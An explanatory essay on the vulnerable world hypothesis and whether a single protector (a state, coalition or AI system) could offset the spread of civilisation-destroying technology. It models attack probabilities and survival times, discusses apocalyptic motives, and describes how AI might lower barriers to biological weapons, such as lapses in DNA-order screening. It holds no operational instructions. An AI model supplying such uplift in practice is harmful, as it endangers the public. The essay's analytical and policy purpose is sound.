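# The spread of civilisation-destroying technology, and the case for and against a single protector

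## What is the argument for relying on one protector?

Some technologies are destructive enough that a few people using them could ruin a whole society. Nuclear weapons are the established example, and engineered pathogens may be another. The danger depends on how powerful the technology is and how many actors (states, groups or individuals) can use it. Growth in that number is called proliferation. One response is to rely on a single protector, meaning a state, company, coalition or AI system strong enough to defend everyone else without their help.

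### A bomb from glass, metal and a battery

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. He starts with the physicist Leo Szilard, who read in a newspaper on 12 September 1933 that Lord Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Physicists later found that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines instead that a bomb could have been made by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

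Szilard cannot tell his colleagues why they must stop publishing without spreading the idea, but few of them will stop if he gives no reason. In the story, he and Albert Einstein persuade President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside guarded laboratories. The ban fails because expelled students guess the reason for it, employees talk, spies carry the secret abroad and foreign scientists work it out. Governments also cannot clear a country of glass and metal. Extortionists, nihilists and people who are merely curious destroy cities. In Bostrom's optimistic ending, people abandon the cities and live without electricity, under constant police raids and the threat of execution on the spot for possessing forbidden materials. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can assemble another bomb, and anyone who later rebuilds industry can make the bomb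 again.

The real world escaped this because fissile material is scarce. When Bostrom wrote, nine states had nuclear weapons and, as far as anyone knew, no non-state group ever had. He partly credits treaties, but those treaties dealt with a weapon that only a large industrial effort could produce. A calculation in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, by the scientist Michael Nielsen (2023), makes the escape look less secure. At ordinary wholesale prices, the electricity equivalent to a one-kilotonne explosion costs about $50,000, while the Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars. The expense therefore came from obstacles other than energy, and nobody could have said how hard those would be before the physics was known.

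### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put a ball back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed in their effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn holds at least one black ball. Bostrom's precise version is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation "extremely likely", unless civilisation has sufficiently left what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition".

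That condition is the present state of the world, and it has three features. First, states have limited capacity for preventive policing, so they cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make illegal acts by individuals or small groups virtually impossible, even acts that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly oppose. Second, the world has limited capacity for global governance and cannot reliably solve coordination problems between states when vital security interests are at stake. Third, actors have different motives. Many pursue money, power or convenience, while a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

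Bostrom defines civilisational devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. Neither has happened in modern times. He estimates that the two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of humanity, and that world GDP fell by 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression. This threshold is still well below existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or the permanent loss of most of what humanity could become. Bostrom sets it there because he thinks a disaster short of extinction could be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic preventive measures.

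He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but says it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. Nielsen supports that caution by imagining a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide, where nothing burns, and with grains of magnesium strewn over its surface. Its inhabitants would not suspect that fire was possible until they had learned a good deal of chemistry, and then one of them could set the planet alight. The example shows that a world can be vulnerable without anyone suspecting it, but gives no reason to think that Earth is such a world. Nielsen also describes a "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which capabilities of that kind are extremely unlikely ever to appear, and a range of positions between the two hypotheses. For AI, *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) is closer to the friendly end. It foresees substantial risks as dangerous abilities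 spread from the major laboratories, but describes a world of the easy-bomb kind as an unlikely result.

### Many weak actors, or a few strong ones

The easy-nukes story illustrates what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. The more destructive the technology is, the harder it can be to use and still pose this threat. If five semi-skilled people had to work for a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotonnes, most cities might well survive, and the world would perhaps not count as vulnerable. But if the same team could spend the year making a biological agent that kills billions from a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years. The attackers would not need to know of one another, since several hundred strangers could cause the devastation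 by each destroying one city.

A Type-2a vulnerability requires only a few powerful actors with ordinary motives. Technology gives them the ability to devastate civilisation and an incentive to use it. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s both superpowers could retaliate after a nuclear attack, in part because neither could find all of the other's submarines, and nuclear strategists widely credit this with steadying the Cold War. Suppose submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect. Whichever side fired first would have come through relatively unscathed, and mutual fear could have started the war without either side wanting it. (Bostrom has two further types. In Type-2b a great many people each do slight damage that adds up, as in a much worse version of global warming; in Type-0 an invention carries a hidden danger and causes devastation by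 accident.)

The distinction matters because a protector may fix a Type-1 vulnerability while worsening a Type-2a one. A power able to police every workshop on Earth would catch the lone bomb-maker, but rival states would have good reason to fear it. A shield that stops every incoming missile also lets its owner strike first without fear of retaliation, so rivals who see it being built have a motive to attack before it is ready.

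*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes the same pressure in AI. Under what it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a form of deterrence modelled on nuclear deterrence, rivals answer any state's aggressive bid for unilateral dominance in AI with preventive sabotage. A would-be protector is therefore in danger from the time its ambition becomes visible until it is strong enough to withstand its rivals. Haste adds to the danger. Bostrom notes that the leader in a race to build superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental work) may have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone more reckless.

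### The argument in five premises

Bostrom writes that, as far as his hypothesis goes, it would be enough for one superpower to become so dominant that it could impose a rescue scheme on the rest of the world in a dire emergency. He does not recommend this, and he declines to weigh the gains against the drawbacks. In *How vulnerable is the world?* (2021), Bostrom and van der Merwe use the word "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making entity, which could be a world government, a hegemon or a very robust system of cooperation between states. They also take no stand on which is best.

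A case for the protector therefore needs more than the vulnerable world hypothesis. "Unilateral defence argument" is a descriptive label for the claim that one sufficiently strong protector can offset the danger of widespread access to destructive technology. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. Access to some technology that can devastate civilisation will spread to many actors.
2. Some of those who gain access will use it.
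3. One actor can be strong enough to stop them.
4. That actor will in fact stop them, on everyone's behalf.
5. The protector's power is a lesser danger than the one it removes.

A person can accept the vulnerable world hypothesis in full and still reject this argument, because the hypothesis does not support premises 4 and 5.

In *The Case for Tyranny*, the philosopher Michael Huemer (2020) supports premise 1 by extrapolating a trend. He argues that as technologies advance, they produce larger effects at lower cost, and people can still use them for bad ends. If the trend continues far enough, one person will be able to destroy everything cheaply. The trend fits a great many tools, but it doesn't show when that would happen. A reader also objected that civilisation might grow as fast as the weapons do, for instance by spreading to other planets. Huemer answered that humanity looks much closer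 to world-destroying weapons than to living on other planets.

*AI and Cheap Weapons*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, offers a more specific mechanism. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and tried to make biological weapons, but it failed because it lacked expertise, which a capable AI model could supply. This ability could spread even if developers didn't release such a model, because better algorithms make each level of capability cheaper to reach. On this account, a leading developer's monopoly lasts only for the capability lag, the time between the first actor gaining an ability and many others gaining it. Releasing an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, ends the monopoly at once because the developer cannot withdraw access. Premise 1 depends on whether the ability to cause mass destruction is in fact spreading, which is an empirical question.

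Premise 2 rests on the apocalyptic residual. The premise's strength depends on how the chance of at least one attack rises with the number of people able to carry one out, and therefore on why wider access should raise the risk at all.

### Stopping attacks, or withholding the means

Premise 3 comes in two forms. In defence by interception, other actors have the means of destruction and the protector stops or neutralises each attack. In defence by denial, the protector prevents others from ever acquiring those means.

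Threats of retaliation restrained the nuclear powers, but they do not restrain a terrorist who is willing to die. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that once rogue actors have advanced AI, deterrence no longer works, so someone has to actually defend against each offensive technology. This is hard because the defender must guard many weak points, while the attacker needs to succeed only once. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* (2025) calls this the "many-to-one" problem, but says defensive AI might tip the balance towards the defender in key areas.

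A policy of pure interception would fail if even one catastrophic technology were offence-dominant, meaning that attacking with it is much cheaper or easier than defending against it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls it "overwhelmingly likely" that at least one such technology will arrive, and suggests biological weapons as a possible case. That confidence is hard to check because it concerns inventions that nobody has made yet. The paper's more modest claim about timing is easier to accept. Engineers may eventually harden all critical computer systems against attack, but AI systems able to attack them will probably exist before then. In its interception form, premise 3 depends on whether one defender can stop attacks once many people have the means to carry them out.

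*Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, a forum essay, makes the case for denial most plainly. It argues that advanced AI may make ultra-destructive weapons cheap, and that some of those weapons will have no workable defence. Mutual deterrence breaks down as more actors acquire them, so the only option left is to limit their spread in advance. Only an authority with a strategic advantage over everyone else can enforce that limit. Delay makes enforcement harder, because the authority must watch more people each time the cost of training AI falls. The essay predicts that the United States and China will nationalise their leading laboratories and hold the monopoly together, so the protector would be a coalition of two countries.

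Interception requires defence to be feasible, at least for the protector, whereas the argument for denial starts from the claim that it is not. Anyone who makes both arguments has to say which technologies each one applies to. A protector could combine the two, denying what it can and intercepting what gets through, but interception would offer little protection against an offence-dominant weapon, so denial would have to be almost perfect.

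The denial form of premise 3 depends on whether any power can keep civilisation-destroying technology from everyone else, through surveillance, world government or control of materials. AI companies practise a mild form of denial called gated release, in which they give a model only to selected users, usually so that those users can prepare defences first. The restrictions on the strongest models in 2026 are a small test of denial. They also bear on premise 4, because they show whether those with early access used the time to protect anyone else.

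### Whether the protector would protect, and at what price

A state that can stop every attack on its own cities may not make the same effort to protect cities elsewhere. Premise 4 is easier to defend under denial, because a power that keeps dangerous weapons from others also preserves its own lead, so self-interest is reason enough to do it. Under interception, it must repeatedly use its own resources to protect strangers. If the protector is an AI system, there is also doubt about whether people could control it. *AI and Cheap Weapons* warns that nobody can guarantee human control of a superintelligent AI.

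The writers disagree most about premise 5. A single protector would concentrate power, meaning that a few people could impose their will and no one else could check or remove them. The essay on offence-dominant weapons judges this outcome "probably ok", because advanced AI would create so much wealth that a slight preference for other people's welfare among a few of the rulers would be enough to give everyone a good life. A commenter replied that rulers also have an urge to dominate, which is often stronger than their concern for others, and that ordinary people have had political weight only when they could threaten the powerful. Premise 5 depends mainly on what a protector could do to the people it protects, which also matters for premise 4.

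The threshold for devastation matters because premise 5 may compare a recoverable disaster with a permanent one. A disaster that kills 15 per cent of humanity is appalling, but the survivors could in principle rebuild. Concentrated power may end in lock-in, an arrangement so secure that those living under it can no longer change it. If the locked-in order were bad enough, it would itself be an existential catastrophe. Bostrom acknowledges that a world government captured by a pernicious ideology might never permit the experiments that would reveal a better way. The protector therefore has to be safe enough to be preferable to a recoverable disaster, which is a harder test than being preferable to human extinction.

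Even if we grant all five premises, the argument shows only that one protector would be better than unprotected proliferation, not that it would be better than every other arrangement. Huemer sees constant monitoring of everyone as a possible answer, but insists that it must cover government officials too. His final option is a "better alternative", which he leaves blank for readers to fill in. The essay on offence-dominant weapons holds that there is no reasonable alternative to monopoly. Bostrom and van der Merwe's list of singletons includes one possible candidate, cooperation robust enough for states to act as a single decision-maker without any one of them ruling the rest. If that or some other arrangement could protect people without a single dominant power, nobody would have to accept the danger in premise 5.

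## Why does wider access to destructive technology raise the risk?

Suppose a thousand people can each use some destructive technology, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of using it in a given year. The chance that a particular person refrains is 0.999999. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them refrain is 0.999999 multiplied by itself a thousand times, or about 99.9 per cent. That leaves a 0.1 per cent chance that at least one of them uses it. With N actors and a probability p for each, the chance of at least one use is

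1 − (1 − p)^N.

Keeping p at one in a million and raising N gives these results:

| Capable actors | Average number of uses per year | Chance of at least one use |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |
| 100 million | 100 | near certainty |

While the risk is small, doubling the number of actors about doubles it. A million actors will produce one use a year on average, but some years will have none and others two or three, so the chance of at least one use in a given year is 63 per cent rather than 100. Above ten million actors, that chance is already close to 100 per cent, but the average number of uses keeps growing. The risk also builds up over time. A thousand actors who pose a risk of 0.1 per cent in one year pose a risk of nearly 10 per cent over a century.

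### How long a civilisation might last

*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) uses the same formula to estimate how long a technical civilisation survives, partly to explain why astronomers have found no signs of others. E is the number of people, coalitions or states able to end civilisation, and P is the yearly probability that each of them will do so, whether from hatred, folly or incompetence. Sotos assumes that the first use of the technology always ends civilisation. The chance of surviving y years is then (1 − P)^(Ey), and the median survival time is roughly 0.7/(EP) years.

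Sotos put E, the number of people able to destroy civilisation, at about two when he wrote, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. To estimate how large E could become, he counted authors in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. About 1.56 million names appeared on papers under the heading "genetic techniques" between 2008 and 2015, almost 180,000 of them on five or more papers. He uses these people as a stand-in for those who could exploit a dangerous technique that nobody has yet described, though he accepts that far fewer were engineering organisms.

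Sotos argues that a few new inventions could quickly raise E, the number of capable actors, to 10,000. If each of them had a one-in-ten-million chance per year of ending civilisation, the accumulated risk would reach 1 per cent in about ten years and 50 per cent in about 700. He also imagines hospitals around the world employing a million people who might engineer viruses every working day to treat patients. To keep the risk below 1 per cent over a decade, each of them would need a yearly probability under one in a billion, which Sotos thinks may be impossible given human nature. All these times shorten if E grows. For example, growth of 1 per cent a year reduces a median of 600 years to about 190.

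Sotos concludes that humanity's median survival time is decades to centuries, but he had no data on P, the yearly probability that any one capable actor ends civilisation. With 180,000 such actors, the median is about 39 years if P is one in ten million and almost 4,000 years if P is one in a billion. The model is more reliable on proportions. If ten times as many people can end civilisation, the median falls to a tenth, unless each of them also becomes ten times less likely to act.

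### Different people, imitation and failure

The formula uses the same p for everyone, which is false, since most people would never use such a weapon and a few certainly would. If exactly one of a million people is sure to attack and the others never would, the average p is still one in a million, but the chance of an attack rises from 63 per cent to 100 per cent. Sotos therefore argues that variation in P shortens survival and that his figures are a best case. He is right about known differences between people, but uncertainty about human nature in general has the opposite effect. If everyone's p is equally likely to be two in a million or zero, the average is again one in a million, but the risk falls to 43 per cent, because half of the time nobody would ever attack. Since nobody knows the true p, his figures are not really a best case.

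People also influence one another. Suppose the million actors belong to a thousand cults of a thousand members, and each cult acts together or not at all. If every member still has a one-in-a-million chance of attacking, the chance of any attack drops from 63 per cent to 0.1 per cent, but an attack now means a thousand uses at once. Clustering therefore makes a single fatal use less likely but a large wave of smaller attacks more likely. Bostrom expects some imitation, because everybody would have the idea in mind after one individual carried out a nuclear attack.

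Many attempts would fail. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, the risk from a million actors falls to 1 per cent, and it takes a hundred million actors to bring it back to 63 per cent. Having the materials and published instructions may not be enough to succeed. *Dual-Use Research and Technological Diffusion* cites interviews about a published virus synthesis that even virologists who know the system find slow and difficult to repeat. It attributes such difficulties partly to tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people have but cannot fully write down.

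In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) consider whether the greater biological danger comes from a few powerful actors or many weak ones. Their model treats an attack as a series of steps that the attacker must complete, and weak actors are more likely to fail. If an attack happens, the likely perpetrator is therefore a powerful actor, even though weak ones are far more numerous. But as the number of steps falls, weak actors quickly become the more likely source.

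Suppose a strong actor has a 90 per cent chance of completing each step, a weak actor has a 50 per cent chance, and there are a hundred weak actors for every strong one. Over ten steps, the strong actor succeeds 35 per cent of the time and each weak actor 0.1 per cent, so the strong actor is a greater danger than the hundred weak ones combined. Over three steps, the strong actor succeeds 73 per cent of the time and each weak actor 12.5 per cent, so the hundred weak actors would produce twelve or thirteen successes on average. A technology can therefore look safe in the hands of amateurs for a long time and become dangerous soon after someone removes a few difficult steps.

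Wider access may raise p as well as N. Years of training and supervision probably filter out some dangerous people, making p lower among experts than among the public, though a person can also acquire the skills in order to attack. As the technology gets easier to use, this filter weakens, and the people able to use it come to resemble the population as a whole.

### How much harm each use does

Total damage depends on how much harm each use does as well as on the number of uses. Bostrom gives the hypothetical examples of a bulky nuclear bomb and a biological agent that kills billions, each of which a small team could make in a year. If five teams built the bomb, five cities would suffer terrible damage but civilisation would continue, whereas one team that succeeded in making the biological agent would be enough to devastate civilisation. Bostrom's threshold for civilisational devastation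 is the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or about 1.2 billion. Reaching it with a weapon that kills a million people per use would take about 1,200 uses.

If a weapon of mass destruction were easy enough to make, a tiny fraction of the population might destroy civilisation. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon and could not be deterred by any threat, a group he calls the "apocalyptic residual". In a world of eight billion that is more than 8,000 people, and if each could destroy a city, civilisation would not survive. With this many potential attackers, chance would have little effect on the total number of attacks. If people act independently and the expected number of attacks is 100, the actual number will nearly always be between 70 and 130.

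Sotos describes an earlier model by Cooper (2013) in which repeated attacks reduce the human population. Cooper assumes that each of ten billion people has a one-in-ten-million chance per year of releasing a biological agent that kills half the population on average. He finds that humanity lasts a mean of 8,000 years before the population falls below 4,000. However, there would be about a thousand releases a year at first, so the first would probably come within a day, and an average release would far exceed Bostrom's threshold. Humanity presumably survives so long because each pandemic also kills potential attackers.

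Bostrom estimates that if governments somehow halved the apocalyptic residual, the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities would fall by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how destructive a new technology of this kind would be. It might let an average person kill a million people, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone, and he treats these as about equally likely. The number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation is therefore just as uncertain.

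Suppose a thousand people are willing to attack, and the number needed to cause devastation could be anything from one to a thousand. Assume the probability is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that a number between 1 and 10 is as likely as one between 10 and 100 or between 100 and 1,000. Removing 500 of the willing people then prevents devastation only if the number needed is between 501 and 1,000, which has a probability of about a tenth. With a million willing people and a range from one to a million, halving their number prevents devastation in about a twentieth of cases.

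This argument is about a technology that nobody has invented yet and that a great many people will be able to use. Halving the number of dangerous users does much more good when few people have access. If the chance of a fatal use is 1 per cent a year, halving their number cuts it to half a per cent and, in Sotos's model, doubles the median survival time. Bostrom himself says that closer screening of laboratory staff could make a real difference in the first few years, while only specialists can use a technology, and that the delay could allow time for other countermeasures.

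### People whom threats do not stop

The threat of punishment deters attackers who expect to lose more from it than they would gain from the attack. They must therefore have something to lose, such as life, liberty, a country or a cause. Someone who plans to die in the attack has already accepted the heaviest penalty that a court or an enemy could impose. Bostrom argues that for a sufficiently destructive technology, deterrence would be inadequate even if the authorities were certain to catch every perpetrator. The prospect of capture does not deter attackers who are willing to die, and catching them afterwards does not undo the damage.

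Some non-state groups have something to lose. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, judge that the near-certainty of being identified and punished is more likely to deter some of them from nuclear terrorism. Others, including ISIS and American accelerationist groups (which want to hasten the collapse of society), try to provoke retaliation because they hope for a wider war or want to fulfil apocalyptic beliefs. A more credible threat of retaliation could make an attack more attractive to these groups.

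Deterrence therefore greatly lowers p for most actors but leaves it unchanged, or even raises it, for a few. There is a fair chance that none of the nine nuclear states is among those few, but millions of capable individuals would almost certainly include some. In that case, the average p after deterrence matters less than the number of people who are not deterred.

### Accidents and honest mistakes

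Someone could cause a catastrophe by accident. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, quote the astronomer Martin Rees's warning that if millions of people could set off a doomsday machine, one person's error might be enough. Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, argues that far more people could bring about an existential catastrophe by accident than are likely to do so on purpose. Each person capable of causing a catastrophe adds a risk of deliberate use and a risk of accidental use, and checks for bad intentions reduce only the first.

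Well-funded experts make such errors too. In 1954 American scientists predicted that the Castle Bravo nuclear test would yield four to eight megatons. It yielded fifteen, because they had wrongly assumed that part of the fuel would not contribute to the reaction. Fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Sotos attributes a worldwide pandemic in the late 1970s to an organism that a laboratory had preserved, whose descendants circulated for 30 years. Wider access would extend such technology to people with less training and fewer colleagues to check their work.

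Good intentions do not fully remove the risk either. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe a problem they call the unilateralist's curse. It arises when several people can each take a step that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery or releasing a genetically altered organism. Each wants to take it only if it would do more good than harm, but has to estimate this and may be wrong. The step goes ahead as soon as one person judges it worthwhile, so whether it happens depends on the most optimistic estimate. The more people there are, the further that estimate is likely to lie above the truth.

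Suppose publishing a discovery would do more harm than good, with a true value of −1, and each scientist's estimate of that value contains a random error drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single scientist will wrongly think publication beneficial about 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one scientist makes this mistake is almost exactly 50 per cent with four scientists, 58 per cent with five and 97 per cent with twenty. The formula is the same as for deliberate attacks, but p is now the chance of an honest misjudgement and is much larger than one in a million.

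Bostrom and colleagues write that until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then pieced the mechanism together and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether publication was a mistake. They are more confident that Thomas Austin made a mistake when he released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, believing they could do little harm.

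They advise people to hold back when others could take the same step. In one of their calculations, a person acting alone should go ahead whenever the estimated value is above zero, but each of four people in that position should require an estimate above 1. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that unilateral action has often been beneficial, and notes that their paper concedes history does not clearly support its principle. The objection is fair for most inventions and disclosures. A good step is more likely to be taken when many people are free to take it, and a cautious majority can be wrong. The objection is weaker for a technology that can devastate civilisation, because nobody can undo one mistaken use.

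### How many people would do it?

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the best-documented case of a group that wanted catastrophe and worked towards it. Its leader, Asahara Shoko, came to believe that Aum had to bring on the apocalypse and that he would emerge from it as a new Christ. According to Kallenborn and Ackerman, the cult turned to violence after it failed to win seats in the Japanese parliament. It sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and a device for causing earthquakes. Its biological programme failed for lack of expertise, but on 20 March 1995 its members released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway, killing thirteen people and injuring thousands.

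Bostrom notes that al-Qaeda also sought nuclear and biological weapons, and thinks it would probably have used them. Torres does not count it among the groups that would cause human extinction. Torres argues that an actor would do that deliberately only if it placed no value on its own survival and also wanted everyone else to die. Suicide bombers usually die for a group that they hope will live on, and states and political terrorists generally want to change humanity rather than destroy it. The two judgements are compatible, because an attack on a few large cities could serve al-Qaeda's aims while extinction would defeat them.

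The size of the apocalyptic residual depends on the sort of catastrophe being considered. Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, separates four aims: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation, provoking an apocalyptic war and causing extinction. Any of these could lead to civilisational devastation, which falls well short of extinction, so the residual can include groups that expect their own members to survive and rebuild. In the 1970s, for example, the Chicago group RISE planned to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a small number of environmentally minded revolutionaries.

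Kallenborn and Ackerman find three kinds of belief that could motivate such an attack. Some groups think that a corrupt world must end so that a better one can replace it. Some extreme environmentalists regard humanity as a disease of the planet; a contributor to the *Earth First! Journal* in 1989 called for research on a virus that would kill only humans. The third is a strong form of negative utilitarianism, the moral view that reducing suffering matters most. Someone who holds this strong form might conclude that ending all human life would be a kindness. Kallenborn and Ackerman know of no violent group that has explicitly adopted it.

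Individuals can want to destroy humanity without sharing a doctrine with anyone. Torres thinks the two teenagers who murdered thirteen people at Columbine High School in 1999 would have pressed a doomsday button if they had had one. Nobody can test that guess, but Kallenborn and Ackerman also consider it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's eight billion people would want to exterminate humanity. They take comfort from the difficulty of doing so, which at present is much greater for one person than for a group. If one person in a thousand had the motive, the chance that all five members of a random group shared it would be one in a quadrillion. Groups do not form at random, since leaders recruit and persuade, as Asahara did, but the need for accomplices still considerably reduces the threat. A technology that one person could use alone would remove this protection.

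Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that the likelihood of terrorists causing existential harm is "extremely low" at least in the near to medium term. They add that terrorists with modest abilities could sabotage measures against some other catastrophe, though this would be fatal only in unusual circumstances. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism's Existential Threat* describes the wish to wipe out humankind as "by no means common among terrorists". In *Catastrophic nuclear terrorism*, Ackerman and Potter (2008) thought terrorists were unlikely to use nuclear weapons in the near future but warned that the risk could grow significantly.

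Some scientists go further and think the whole danger is slight. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* reports that, in discussions with life scientists in Switzerland, most rated the risk of biological misuse as very low compared with other criminal or terrorist threats. One argument was that many of the tools had been available for years, yet only one large-scale misuse of research had occurred, the anthrax letters of 2001. A forum essay, *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, accepts that bioterrorism has been extremely rare but attributes this mostly to technical limits. It argues that many people and groups would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the means were widely available.

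Attacks may have been rare because few people want to carry them out, or because many want to but cannot. The historical record fits both explanations, which differ only about what would happen if the technical obstacles fell. Which one is right therefore matters most if the ability to cause mass destruction is spreading. Aum supports the technical explanation, since it had the motive and the money and still killed only thirteen people on the subway. But it is one group, and its case does not show that many others would attack if they had better tools.

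Even a record with no attacks would be weak evidence about the very small probabilities that matter here. Suppose all 180,000 of Sotos's frequent authors could have ended civilisation throughout the eight years he examined, and none did. That would be about 1.4 million person-years without an attack. By a standard statistical rule (divide three by the number of trials), we could then be 95 per cent confident only that the yearly probability per person was below about two in a million. Sotos's hospital example requires one in a billion, which would take about three billion person-years without an attack to establish.

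## Is the ability to cause mass destruction spreading?

Only nine states have nuclear weapons, more than eighty years after the first one exploded, although the basic physics has been in textbooks for decades. Knowledge can evidently spread a long way without the ability to use it. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) credits treaties and inspections for the small number of nuclear states. These worked because fissile material is hard to get and the plants that produce it are large enough to see. Inspectors concentrate on the material because the last stage, assembling a weapon, can happen unnoticed in a small laboratory. They have still sometimes failed, and largely missed an extensive secret programme in Iraq until 1991.

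The economist Robin Hanson doubts that destruction is getting easier in other fields either. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, he answers people who warn that small groups can do ever more damage with guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, computer hacking and financial crashes. He has yet to see anyone produce a data series showing such a trend for any of them. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can kill no more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, who plotted an index of the lethality of weapons through history. The index rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but per dollar, nuclear weapons came out about level with the AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.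 (One of Hanson's readers objected that a thief pays for neither the weapon nor the team.)

This counts against Huemer's argument, which treats destruction getting easier as a general trend. It counts less against a claim about one technology. A data series of past attacks could stay flat for decades while some weapon became steadily easier to make. Sandberg and Nelson's model of attack steps produces this pattern. Hanson was also writing in 2018, when no chatbot could give useful advice on laboratory work. His demand for data is reasonable, and researchers have since collected some, mostly in biology.

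### Six barriers

To make a weapon of mass destruction, people need knowledge, hands-on skill, materials, money and time, and they have to keep the work secret until it is done. AI lowers some of these barriers much more than others, so its effect depends on which barriers are stopping people from making a given weapon.

*AI and Cheap Weapons* separates weapons limited by expertise from weapons limited by physical materials. Cyberattacks require almost nothing except expertise. Biological weapons require a great deal of expertise, but according to the essay, a non-state group could afford the other costs. Even with free expert advice, building a nuclear weapon would still require expensive uranium enrichment and industrial-scale manufacturing. Chemical weapons fall in between, because governments tightly control the ingredients of nerve agents, though the essay warns that AI could help people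 get round these controls. If this is right, AI will spread the ability to attack computers long before it spreads the ability to build a nuclear bomb.

In biology, new technology has also made materials easier to get, because companies now make DNA to order. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. When he wrote, no federal rule required American suppliers to screen their orders. The United States has since imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to a *Science* article listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, and biosecurity experts gave them "tempered praise". A government can therefore make materials harder to get again, but it can hardly do the same with knowledge that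 people already have.

Hands-on laboratory skill comes largely with time. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), written for SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological threats, ranks laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. A novice can pick up basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or weeks without it. Carrying out a whole procedure reliably takes weeks to months, and diagnosing a failure that no manual describes takes years. Jia and colleagues accept that the expert judgement needed for such diagnosis is a real barrier, but they argue that the simplest misuse of biology requires only the basic skills, which very many people have. American institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022. The claim about the simplest misuse matters most, but readers have to take it largely on trust, since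 no responsible author would publish the details that support it.

A biology laboratory is also much easier to hide than an enrichment plant. AI may help people conceal a weapons programme, but it also helps those looking for one. Using a company's model leaves a record with that company, unlike running an open-weight model on one's own computer. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had stopped several attempts that year by scientists whose research could have contributed to biological weapons, as the Brazilian news site Último Segundo reported in *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026).

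### When skill no longer filters people

In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy warned that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would bring mass destruction within reach of individuals and small groups, because these technologies would not need large facilities or rare raw materials. Amodei builds on this warning, adding that mass destruction requires both ability and motive, which he suggests have been negatively correlated. A person able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a disciplined personality and a promising career to lose, and people like that seldom want to kill large numbers of strangers.

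There have been exceptions. Theodore Kaczynski, a mathematician, sent bombs and evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. Bruce Ivins, who worked in biodefence, seems to have been behind the anthrax letters of 2001. But such cases were rare, and Amodei fears that AI will give a "disturbed loner" the abilities of a trained virologist without the years of training that used to filter such people out.

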